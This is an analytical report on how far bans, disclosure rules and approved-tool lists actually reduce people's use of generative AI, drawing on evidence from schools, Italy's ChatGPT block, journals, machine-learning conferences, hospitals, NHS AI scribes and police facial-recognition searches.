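One explanation is that men are more willing to ignore the ban. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, tested this with a vignette experiment, which asked students at a leading Norwegian business school what they would do in an imaginary situation. The sample was 486 students, according to Urban (2024), in *Featured in The Economist*. A ban lowered intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 among women. Humlum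 and Vestergaard, who cite the study, interpret it as showing that the gender gap in ChatGPT use arises largely because male students keep using it when it is banned.

A rule like this removes the most conscientious users first. Carvajal and colleagues found that high-achieving women were already especially unlikely to use AI, so a ban that nobody enforces could leave the tool mostly to students who care less about the rule. The vignettes don't show whether the remaining use would also be more careless.

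In a survey at an American liberal arts college, reported in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 52.5% of students said they would be likely or extremely likely to use AI if its use were unrestricted. The figure was 42.2% with no explicit policy, almost the same (40.9%) if students had to cite AI, and 13.3% under a ban. The figure under a ban was therefore about a quarter of the unrestricted figure and just under a third of the no-policy figure. Men were much more likely than women to say they would use AI under a ban.

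Students can easily say they intend to obey a ban, and they may have reason to sound well behaved when their own college surveys them. Researchers who need a ban to hold therefore check compliance. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), they put students in a room with prepared computers, told one group not to use any AI assistant, had proctors note violations, and asked about AI use again in an exit survey.

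Schools can enforce a chatbot ban in an exam hall but not in a pupil's home. New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in early 2023, then reversed course within months. The block did not cover phones or home computers, so pupils could follow it at school and still have ChatGPT write their essays at home. In September 2026, New York and Los Angeles both introduced new restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI, which are too recent for anyone to have studied them over a full school year. To estimate how much use continues under these restrictions, researchers would need a similar city without them and a measure of homework as well as classroom use, because the most likely failure is that pupils switch to a device or channel the rule does not cover.

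Teachers already do some of the enforcement themselves. In the revised Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of chatbots, most of it monitoring and responding to students' use. Many of those with new tasks mentioned detecting AI-written homework.

### How much hiding the estimates can bear

Estimates based on what people reported put the share of chatbot use remaining under a ban between about 0.2 and 0.5. Estimates based on software that looked for AI text among crowd workers in 2023 were higher, between 0.6 and 0.9. This difference could mean that bans mostly lead people to lie about their use, and that the one-third figure from Denmark is wrong.

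The Danish figure is too low for that to be the whole explanation. Among crowd workers who were not asked to avoid chatbots, there were 57 admissions for every 100 detected users. Among those asked directly, there were only about 13, so users were less than a quarter as likely to admit it. If Danish workers under a ban had hidden their use to the same degree, the true remaining share would be about 1.5, meaning that bans had raised chatbot use by half, which is hard to believe.

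Danish workers probably hid less of their AI use because they had less to fear. The crowd workers were answering the same people who were paying them and had asked them not to use AI. The Danes were answering Statistics Denmark through an official digital mailbox, and their employers had no part in it. Still, some must have kept quiet. If half of the workers under a ban who would otherwise have said yes denied it, the remaining share would be two thirds instead of one third. For employer bans, the true figure seems most likely to lie between the two, though this estimate is quite uncertain because of how employers choose to ban.

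### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The block lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI responded to the privacy concerns. The block was closer to a rule on a developer than a rule on use, since the dispute was with OpenAI and ordinary Italians lost access to the site as a result.

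The country's restriction applied only to ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a computer appear to be in another country, could still reach ChatGPT, and guides explaining how circulated online.

Nobody has counted how many Italians kept using chatbots after they were told not to. Economists instead studied GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code and where every public action is time-stamped. These records don't rely on people admitting that they used a chatbot, but they measure output rather than use.

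Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. They compared the change in Italy after it blocked ChatGPT with the change in the other two countries. The probability that an Italian developer released a new version of some software fell by about 50% on the first two business days of the block, then recovered. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose in Italy relative to other EU countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost two days to finding a way round the block.

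The 50% drop was from a low base. On an average day 2.4% of these users made a release, and the block reduced that by 1.2 percentage points. The effect appeared only among users who listed an organisation on their profile. Other measures of their activity, including total actions and the amount of code submitted, showed no statistically significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. The original paper's main effect disappeared. Experienced developers showed no systematic change in overall output, only a small decline in routine work such as fixing simple problems. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir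 and Raschky now think that ChatGPT may have been slowing novices down with wrong answers. They describe the evidence on VPNs and Tor as tentative.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) object that four working days is too short a period for studying software development, which runs in cycles of design, testing and feedback. They tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages. In their data, novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

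The longer window is an improvement, and a 6.4% fall is much more plausible than 50%. But the two teams disagree even about the direction of the effect on beginners, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or a switch to other AI tools could have distorted their results, and concluded that neither mattered much.

If their estimate is right, the block did keep a fair number of people from ChatGPT, since a block that everyone evaded would not have lowered output for four weeks. Turning it into a remaining share takes an assumption about what a watertight block would have done:

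remaining share = 1 − (observed fall in output ÷ fall under a watertight block)

Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Suppose ChatGPT helped its users as much. If a third of Italian developers used it, a fully effective block would have cut total output by about 8%, and the remaining share would be 0.2. If two thirds used it, the block would have cut output by about 15%, and the remaining share would be just under 0.6. No one knows which estimate is closer, and the 26% figure is for a different tool.

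Output also doesn't show whether people evaded the block or complied without slowing down. A developer who reached ChatGPT through a VPN and one who switched to Copilot would both have kept working at their usual speed, so they would look the same in the GitHub records.

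## Bans and disclosure rules in scientific publishing

The GitHub records from Italy show how much programmers produced, but not whether a chatbot helped. Scientific publishing gives more direct evidence because journals post their AI rules online and researchers can examine the articles afterwards. Many journals require authors to disclose AI use. A group of cancer journals banned reviewers from using AI and largely trusted them to comply, while some conferences looked for offenders and rejected their papers.

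### Estimating AI use from word counts

To turn chatbots' favourite words into an estimate of AI use, researchers measure how often each word appears in human text and in chatbot text. They then take a large batch of new writing, such as every abstract published in a given month, and treat it as a mixture of the two:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

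Here α is the share of AI text in the batch. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 11 of every 1,000 chatbot sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in this month's batch, α is 0.2. An estimate from a single word would be unreliable, so He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, used all the adjectives at once and found the α that best fit the counts.

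The estimate applies to the whole batch and can't identify any particular paper. It can be too high in technical fields with a formulaic style, or where many authors write English as a second language. If scientists pick up "pivotal" from reading chatbot prose, their own sentences will start to count as AI text. The method also can't distinguish abstracts a chatbot wrote from those where it only fixed the grammar.

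Other detectors score one document at a time. Running them on text written before ChatGPT existed shows how often they mistake human writing for AI writing. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 18,467 such abstracts submitted to cancer journals, and it wrongly flagged only 40. That test doesn't cover human writing that a chatbot has polished. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Saha and colleagues of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classed polished human reviews as AI-written.

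### Journals that require disclosure

He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025 about 70% of the journals had a policy. 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy for the other 1,529. AI-assisted text grew rapidly from 2023 in journals with and without a policy, and the growth rates did not differ significantly. Three other detection methods gave similar trends.

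The share of AI use that remained under the rules is close to 1, so the rules had no measurable effect on use. But an author who uses ChatGPT and says so has obeyed a disclosure rule. Only 27 journals had a rule meant to reduce use, and He and Bu grouped them with the disclosure journals because there were so few. The study therefore gives almost no information about bans, despite a title about failing to "curb" AI.

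He and Bu also lacked the dates on which journals introduced their policies, so a journal that adopted one in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout, including the two years before. Nearly 800 more journals added a disclosure rule between January and October 2025, some possibly before the last papers in the sample appeared. Both problems make the two groups look more alike than they were. The statistical test also compares only about 30 monthly growth rates in each group, so it could miss a modest difference.

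The disclosure figures are a better test of whether authors follow the rules. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 disclosed that AI had helped with the writing, which is about 0.1%. Two thirds of the 76 were in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all journals had one, so there is little sign that the rule made disclosure more likely. (The full-text sample leans heavily towards open-access journals, where the share with a policy may differ.)

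Disclosure became more common over time. Only 0.01% of papers declared AI help at the start of 2023, and 0.43% did in the first three months of 2025. He and Bu estimated that the AI share in that later quarter was about 40 times the disclosure rate. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported this as one in 40 suspected papers admitting AI use. That is a loose reading, because word counts over a whole batch don't identify individual papers.

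He and Bu may have missed some disclosures because they searched the published text. A few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or through the submission system, where readers never see them. JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, began asking every author directly in 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of these journals. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, roughly ten times what He and Bu found in published papers around that time.

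Some of that gap comes from counting different things. JAMA's figure covers submissions, and about an eighth of the declared uses were for data analysis. Even so, requiring authors to answer a question about AI use probably produces more disclosures than a paragraph in the author guidelines. Disclosures still fall well short of actual use. Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to the cancer journals in 2024. If JAMA's authors used AI as often, only about one user in eight declared it.

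Some authors who don't disclose AI use may be following the rules. Publishers often exempt "light editing" from disclosure without saying where it ends. Alex Glynn, a critic Bradford interviewed for *The Scientist*, wants publishers to remove that ambiguity. An author who asked ChatGPT to smooth a few paragraphs may believe there is nothing to declare, but He and Bu's method would still count those paragraphs.

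### The cancer journals' ban

In late 2023 the American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes ten journals, prohibited peer reviewers from using generative AI. Peer reviewers are unpaid experts who judge a manuscript before a journal accepts it, and banning AI from this work also protects confidential material. Evanko and Di Natale, who work for the association, ran their detector on 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024.

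Detections of AI text in reviewer comments rose from early 2023, dropped in the last quarter of that year, after the ban, and then resumed a linear rise. Evanko and Di Natale describe the drop as more than 50%, but their counts fell from 46 to 34, or about a quarter. They may have measured the drop against the earlier trend, but their abstract doesn't explain the figure. The counts are safer to use, but they are small. If the journals received similar numbers of comments in both quarters, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

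In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviewer comments, or 4.8%. That is about double the rate just before the ban, which was roughly 2.4% if comments arrived evenly through the year. The rate might have risen further without the ban, but the study didn't include similar journals without one, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of AI use remained. At most, one can conclude that reviewers may have paused briefly and that the ban did not stop the growth.

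A ban also makes a disclosure question nearly useless, because anyone who answers "yes" admits to breaking a rule. JAMA Network asked both authors and reviewers about AI use, although its guidance told reviewers not to use AI. No more than 0.9% of reviewers at any of its journals reported using it.

### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest AI conferences, and in computer science, papers at such conferences count as much as journal articles. In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it set up two policies. The published conservative policy barred reviewers from using language models, except incidentally through search engines and spelling or grammar checkers. The permissive policy allowed them to use a model to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

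Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and half were happy with either. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference organisers' statement, that they put reviewers under the ban only if they had chosen it or had accepted either policy. Kim and colleagues mention one exception, 486 reviewers recruited late, who had to follow the ban. Few employers' bans are likely to have had this much consent.

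To check compliance with the ban, the organisers placed a mark in each paper's file that human readers would not see. The mark would usually leave a recognisable trace in any review that a chatbot wrote from the file. A person inspected every case that the software flagged. The organisers put the probability of even one false match, across all the reviews under the ban, at 1 in 10,000.

ICML's organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The conference requires many authors to review other people's papers in order to have their own considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this requirement. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, without further review. They also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

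About 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, were under the ban, so ICML caught between 4% and 5% of them. It caught violations in 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews.

The true rate must be higher, because the check mainly catches reviewers who give a chatbot the whole file and paste its answer into the review form. It can miss those who rewrite the answer, or who ask the chatbot to explain a proof and then write the review themselves. Some models don't follow the mark, though most followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. Reviewers could also have worked around the check, since the method was public for almost the whole review period.

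ICML also ran an experiment, which gives the best available estimate of how a ban changes professionals' AI use. It took reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI, and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and surveyed reviewers anonymously after the reviewing ended. The table compares these results with those from the hidden mark, using the permissive policy as the baseline for the remaining share.

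| Measure | Permissive policy | Ban | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught by the hidden mark (all reviewers) | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| Reviews that Pangram judged at least partly AI-written (randomised reviewers) | 64.6% | 51.8% | 0.8 |
| Reviewers who admitted using AI (survey) | 91.5% | 22.5% | 0.25 |

Only the Pangram row comes from random assignment, so it deserves the most weight. By that measure, four fifths of AI use continued despite the ban. The true share could be somewhat lower, since Pangram may have flagged reviewers who used only a permitted grammar checker. If permitted tools or false alarms accounted for 15 percentage points in each group, the share would be about 0.74. The comparison group was also under a rule that restricted some uses, so the result measures how much further the ban reduced use than those limits did, not the effect of a ban compared with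 no rule.

The survey suggests much higher compliance, but its respondents were volunteers, the best-rated reviewers were overrepresented, and the organisers did not invite people they had already caught. As with the crowd workers in 2023, the rule changed what people admitted far more than what detectors found. Still, the rule did restrain some reviewers. Among those who explained why they had not used AI, 62% mentioned following the policy.

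Some reviewers who had asked for the ban still broke it. Pangram classified 41% of the reviews from this group as at least partly AI-written, against 71% from those who had asked for the permissive policy. That is a ratio of 0.58, which makes the ban look much more effective than a ratio of 0.8 does. Much of the extra difference comes from who chose which policy, and the same may be true when comparing employers with and without bans.

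Reviewers under the permissive policy broke its limits too. In the survey, 36.5% of them reported at least one use that it explicitly forbade, such as having a model identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many of the people who broke the limits had therefore accepted a compromise that already allowed the most popular uses.

The review policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates. ICML randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban and accepted 27.0% of them, compared with 26.5% of the 15,191 papers that stayed. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Since the ban changed AI use only modestly, this result doesn't show what would happen if reviewers stopped using AI altogether.

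### Conferences that check the text

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model in 2026 and held them responsible for its output. In November 2025 the detector company Pangram analysed the conference's public reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were entirely AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

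Pangram sells AI-detection software, so it has an interest in finding a problem. In its tests on reviews from 2022, the software never mistook a human review for a fully AI-generated one, so the 21% figure is more reliable than the broader one, which includes light editing. The broader figure is close to the 52% that Pangram found under ICML's ban a few months later. The two analyses used different versions of the software and covered different reviewers, but their results don't suggest that banning AI had a very different effect from asking people to disclose it.

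ICLR responded that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but only on concrete evidence, because detectors make mistakes. ICLR (2026), the organisers' retrospective, describes how they ran two detectors on every review and alerted the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews, when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. The chairs weighed this as one sign of low quality. Reviewers whom the chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work will lose their place in the pool.

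ICLR checked submitted papers for references to publications that don't exist. Software flagged suspicious references, at least three people checked each paper, and the organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fake. A fake reference is an error in the paper whether or not the author disclosed using a chatbot. ICLR had a rule on disclosing AI use and a rule on the finished work, and it could enforce mainly the second.

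NeurIPS, one of the big AI conferences, banned AI-written papers from its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and had to attest that they had gone no further. The AI detector Pangram flagged every section of 28.2% of the 969 submissions.

The organisers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, and asked for drafts of 123 more as evidence that their authors had done the thinking themselves. They rejected 77 papers on Pangram's score alone. Another 79 had slightly lower scores and another warning sign, such as an author with several solo papers in the track. The last 22 had much lower scores, but their authors had denied using AI or left the declaration blank. At those scores, a paper whose author had declared AI use would not have been rejected.

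These rejections rest on weaker evidence than ICML's. The organisers tested Pangram on only ten passages, each put through a dozen kinds of AI editing and writing, and it flagged none of the permitted kinds, whereas Saha and colleagues tested detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often failed on polished text. To compensate, the organisers set high thresholds, which let some offenders through.

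The attestation also did not stop AI writing from spreading. The share of position papers scoring at least 90% on Pangram rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026, the first year of the ban. In the conference's datasets track, it rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. The two tracks started from such different levels that comparing them can't show whether the ban slowed the spread.

Disclosure rules have had no visible effect on how much people use AI, and most users don't disclose. Bans that rely on people's word may reduce use a little, though the cancer journals' dip was brief and could be chance. ICML's ban, which came with a threat of rejection and a check for violations, cut detectable use by about a fifth. Nobody knows how much of that drop came from the check, because no conference has randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban with a check and others to a ban without one. Checks and penalties clearly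 did remove work that people had already submitted. ICML announced its 497 rejections in March 2026, too late to change that conference's reviews, so any deterrent effect of the rejections can only appear at later conferences.

Reviewers in ICML's survey were pessimistic about enforcement. Several praised the hidden mark but called it "already obsolete" because people and newer models could get around it. Many proposed judging reviewers on the quality of their reviews, and some wanted conferences to supply an approved AI tool that keeps records. NeurIPS is testing a supplied tool this year. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, to use a built-in assistant freely, or to use it with more structured guidance. Kim and colleagues caution that supplying a tool alone would not stop reviewers from using others.

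## Approved-tool lists in medicine and public bodies

Some of ICML's reviewers wanted the conference to supply an AI tool that keeps records. Many hospitals already do something similar. They vet AI products, license the ones that pass, and tell staff not to use others with patient data. Staff ought to follow an approved-tool list more readily than a ban, because it gives them a replacement for their own chatbot. But the hospital has to approve a tool that meets their needs before they find one themselves.

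### From request to listing

UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee* describes how a committee at a university hospital system in California reviews AI models that staff would use for clinical decisions in real time or close to it. Suppose a cardiologist wants software that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight. The table follows the hospital's published procedure, except for the length of the pilot. That comes from Jason Adams, the hospital's director of data and analytics strategy, in Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of ‘shadow AI’*.

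| Stage | What happens | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The cardiologist lines up a clinical champion and an executive sponsor, files an IT request, completes a supplier assessment and describes how staff will use the tool | Depends on the applicant |
| Committee review | The committee, which meets twice a month, judges safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence | Under 2 weeks for simple requests, 2–4 for medium ones, 5–8 for complex ones |
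| Other checks | Procurement, legal, privacy, compliance, risk and IT staff apply their own criteria | Separate from the committee's times |
| Pilot | Some staff use the tool, and the cardiologist returns to the committee with results | A few months, at most a year |
| Full use | The committee clears the tool, and the hospital tracks it in a registry | |
| Changes | Retraining, new features or a new group of patients sends the tool back to the committee | Each time |

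For a complex product, the review and pilot together could take over a year, even if the legal and privacy checks added no time, whereas opening a private ChatGPT account takes a few minutes. The committee's times are estimates, and an incomplete application can cause delays.

A chatbot for drafting letters would usually fall outside this committee's remit because it doesn't influence clinical decisions. For tools like that, hospitals often approve a particular contract rather than a particular model. Kansas Health Institute's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) has a category for ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot and similar products that the hospital has bought and manages. Staff need explicit approval to use hospital data with a personal subscription to the same chatbots, because the hospital's data protection agreements don't cover it. A doctor can therefore break the rule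 by asking a question on a personal account that would be allowed on the hospital's account, even if the model is the same.

Hospitals find it harder to enforce a list of approved tools than to compile one, because a registry includes only the tools the hospital knows about and not what doctors use on their private phones.

### How many clinicians go outside the list

O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 doctors in an American Medical Association survey use AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023. The most common use is summarising medical research (39%), and 17% use it to help with diagnosis.

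In January 2025, a team led by Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University surveyed 1,005 British family doctors (GPs) for *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence* and found that 25% used generative AI in clinical practice. Of the GPs surveyed, 95% had received no formal AI training, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025).

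A much higher British figure appeared in August 2026. Robinson (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 90% of 1,000 NHS professionals used AI in their clinical work, and 65% were largely doing so ahead of formal workplace guidance. Heidi, which sells AI note-taking software to the NHS, commissioned the survey. Use has certainly grown, but the survey covered hospital staff as well as GPs, so the gap between 25% and 90% doesn't measure growth in any one group.

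None of these figures measures how much of the use is unapproved. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) comes closer. The company, which sells AI tools to hospitals, commissioned a survey of 256 healthcare providers and 262 administrators in December 2025, and 17% admitted to using an unauthorised tool at work. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* gives the rates as 15% for providers and 19% for administrators, and reports that one in ten respondents had used such a tool for direct patient care.

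The one-in-ten figure looks too high. One in ten of 518 people is about 52, but only about 38 providers had used an unauthorised tool. Even if all of them had used it on patients, around a dozen administrators must have said they had too. Perhaps administrators who used AI to schedule appointments counted that as patient care. The figure doesn't mean that one in ten doctors is diagnosing patients with an unauthorised chatbot.

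The 17% is also well below most of the figures for office workers. Hospital staff may be more careful, or more reluctant to admit breaking rules about patients.

### Approval is slower than new tools

Public bodies also buy software slowly, and Butler (2026) argues in *Shadow AI in government* that this causes much of the unapproved AI use there, because free chatbots are available at once. Butler works for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to governments and law firms. The company found that about 27% of government professionals use AI tools that their organisation has not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals in all industries. The lower figure doesn't show that officials are more likely to follow the rules, since they may use AI less. Butler's explanation is plausible, but Butler doesn't compare agencies that buy quickly with those that buy slowly.

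Doctors in the NHS in England have good reason to want AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* cites a study, sponsored by NHS England, which found that clinicians using scribes spent 23.5% more of the appointment interacting directly with patients, and that appointments were 8.2% shorter.

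In June 2025, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to health service leaders about AI scribes that did not meet NHS standards. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes him as writing that such tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice." SSLMCs, which represents GPs, told its members that any scribe summarising consultations needed at least Class 1 medical device status, the lowest-risk category. Whoever deployed it also had to assess clinical safety and data protection first.

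Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports the warning that liability for using a non-compliant AI scribe would fall on the local hospital trust, the GP practice or the individual clinician.

NHS England opened a national register of suppliers on 16 January 2026, seven months after telling doctors which scribes to avoid. HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) names the first entrants, including Heidi and Microsoft. To join, suppliers needed Class 1 status, a current assessment against the NHS's digital technology standards, and evidence of benefit, according to NHS England's procurement notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (2026) reports 23 suppliers by late April, and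 NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, dated 8 October, lists 30.

Suppliers on the register certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their applications are complete. It endorses none of them and leaves all assurance to the local trust or practice. A GP who finds a scribe on the register must still wait for the practice to do its own checks, so the register shortens the approval procedure but doesn't replace it. Meanwhile, NHS England has directed local organisations to deploy scribes "at pace."

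The standard then changed on 29 July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). An accompanying letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), explains that some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest billing and record codes for a clinician to review. Scribes that support diagnosis or treatment, or act automatically, still count as medical devices.

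Some products that the 2025 letter ruled out for lacking Class 1 status may therefore have become acceptable without their makers changing anything. The number of non-compliant scribes in the NHS would have fallen that summer even if no doctor had switched tools.

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, objected to the MHRA's decision. The college's *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a scribe does more than type, because it selects what is important enough to include in the summary, and that can influence a diagnosis. The college also thinks clinicians and trusts will now bear more of the responsibility for errors. If so, doctors have less incentive to stick to the approved list. In 2025, a doctor who used a compliant scribe could expect its maker to share the blame for a mistake under the device rules, but that protection is less certain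 if the approved scribe isn't a device either.

Approval doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a supplier could complete every part of the register's application and still sell a scribe that makes mistakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes errors that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England collected. One patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found, because the scribe had dropped "null" from "null demyelination." Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had never mentioned.

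Stanciuc puts the number of scribes in use across the NHS in England at 27. That is close to the number of suppliers on the register, but the scribes in use may not be the ones those suppliers sell.

### The approved tool does less than the forbidden one

Approving a tool quickly won't help if it can't do what the doctor wants. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 45% of people who had used unapproved tools gave a faster workflow as their main reason, and 24% said the tools worked better than the approved ones. Wolters Kluwer presents these as results for providers, and if they are, the 24% is about nine people. Another 26% of the providers were curious or experimenting, compared with 10% of administrators.

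The Swedish survey of physicians cited earlier for its legal argument also asked open questions, such as how AI had changed their work and what had influenced their decision to use it. Petersson and colleagues hired a polling company to question doctors from a panel of healthcare professionals between December 2023 and January 2024. Of the 557 eligible doctors invited, 357 completed the questionnaire, for which each could receive about $148.

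The researchers had not planned to study unapproved tools, but during a first round of coding they noticed that doctors were describing uncertified chatbots, mostly ChatGPT on private accounts and devices. They then restarted the analysis.

Some doctors used ChatGPT to discuss possible diagnoses, as they would with a colleague, or to recall rare conditions. One preferred to describe hard-to-interpret symptoms in English because it worked better than Swedish. Others used it to explain things to patients or to keep up with research. Several had programmed their own tools, one of them partly with open-source AI, and used them to gather information quickly before making decisions, but a hospital can't put such tools on its list if it doesn't know they exist.

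Petersson and colleagues conclude that doctors mainly use these tools to make up for the lack of approved, accessible alternatives. The doctors' answers fit that interpretation but don't prove it. Some used the tools only out of curiosity. None said whether they wanted an officially approved version, and it's unclear how many would have switched to one.

The study can't show how common the practice is, because it excluded doctors who didn't use AI. The survey also counted image recognition and wearable devices as AI, so many of the 357 respondents may never have used a chatbot at work. The study came out in July 2026, but the answers date from about a year after ChatGPT's release, when hospitals had few approved chatbots to offer.

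Buying ChatGPT licences wouldn't have solved the problem for diagnosis, because the chatbot would still have lacked a CE mark. The doctors wanted much more than the approved tools offered, including help choosing treatments when many factors matter, an overview of a patient's medication, and reminders about tests and annual visits.

Part of the problem may be who chooses the tools. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 30% of administrators but only 9% of providers were actively involved in developing AI policy. In the American Medical Association's survey, 85% of doctors wanted their hospital or practice to consult them or involve them directly in decisions about adopting AI. An administrator may reasonably choose a product because it fits the billing system and has a good contract, but that product may be no use to a doctor with a rare case.

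### AI that arrives inside approved software

Staff sometimes use unapproved AI without seeking it out, because the supplier of an approved tool has added AI to it. Adams, at UC Davis Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that even the people requesting a product often don't know it contains AI. If they don't know, the request may never reach the committee that reviews AI.

Medical record systems can combine AI tools that hospital policy treats separately. The Kansas Health Institute's template lists a sepsis predictor and AI-assisted billing codes from Epic, a large supplier of patient record software, under two separate modules of hospital policy. A nurse using the record system would see both as parts of the same program.

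Hospitals have tried to close this gap by checking products when they buy them and again when they change. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, has added AI checkpoints to its IT intake process and is compiling a registry that includes tools adopted before the policy. UC Davis Health requires a new review when a tool is retrained or gains new features. These safeguards work only if somebody notices the change, and a supplier can update software on its own servers while the list still shows the same product name.

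The NHS now distinguishes scribes that are medical devices from scribes that are not, which makes the problem more serious. Suppose a trust approves a scribe that only writes notes, and six months later an update lets it suggest a diagnosis. The scribe may now need device certification, and the trust may be using it without any. In its letter, NHS England says that scribes are likely to start creating discharge summaries and ordering medicines or tests. It tells trusts to review any change that could alter a product's regulatory status, and to secure contractual rights to manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model.

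When a listed tool is updated, a contract with the supplier is probably a better safeguard than an instruction to staff, because the supplier knows about the update before anybody else does. A doctor who uses a listed AI scribe after an update has still followed the rule, so stricter penalties for unapproved use wouldn't help.

### Borrowing access from someone the rule does not bind

Police officers can get around restrictions on facial recognition by asking someone else to run the search. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a large database of faces and returns possible matches. By 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police from using it because they were worried about errors and racial bias. Most of these rules are outright bans rather than approved-tool lists, but the same workaround is possible with either.

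MacMillan (2024), reporting for the Washington Post, reviewed police documents from Austin and San Francisco. Austin's ban on facial recognition dates from 2020. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed police in Leander, a suburb with access to Clearview AI's facial recognition tool, at least six times to ask for searches. Leander police sent results in at least seven more cases where it wasn't clear that anyone had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared that officer's name with each other.

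Austin's city council had foreseen this loophole. Its resolution barred city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger if the city manager agreed. The ban did not stop the officers. An Austin police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches.

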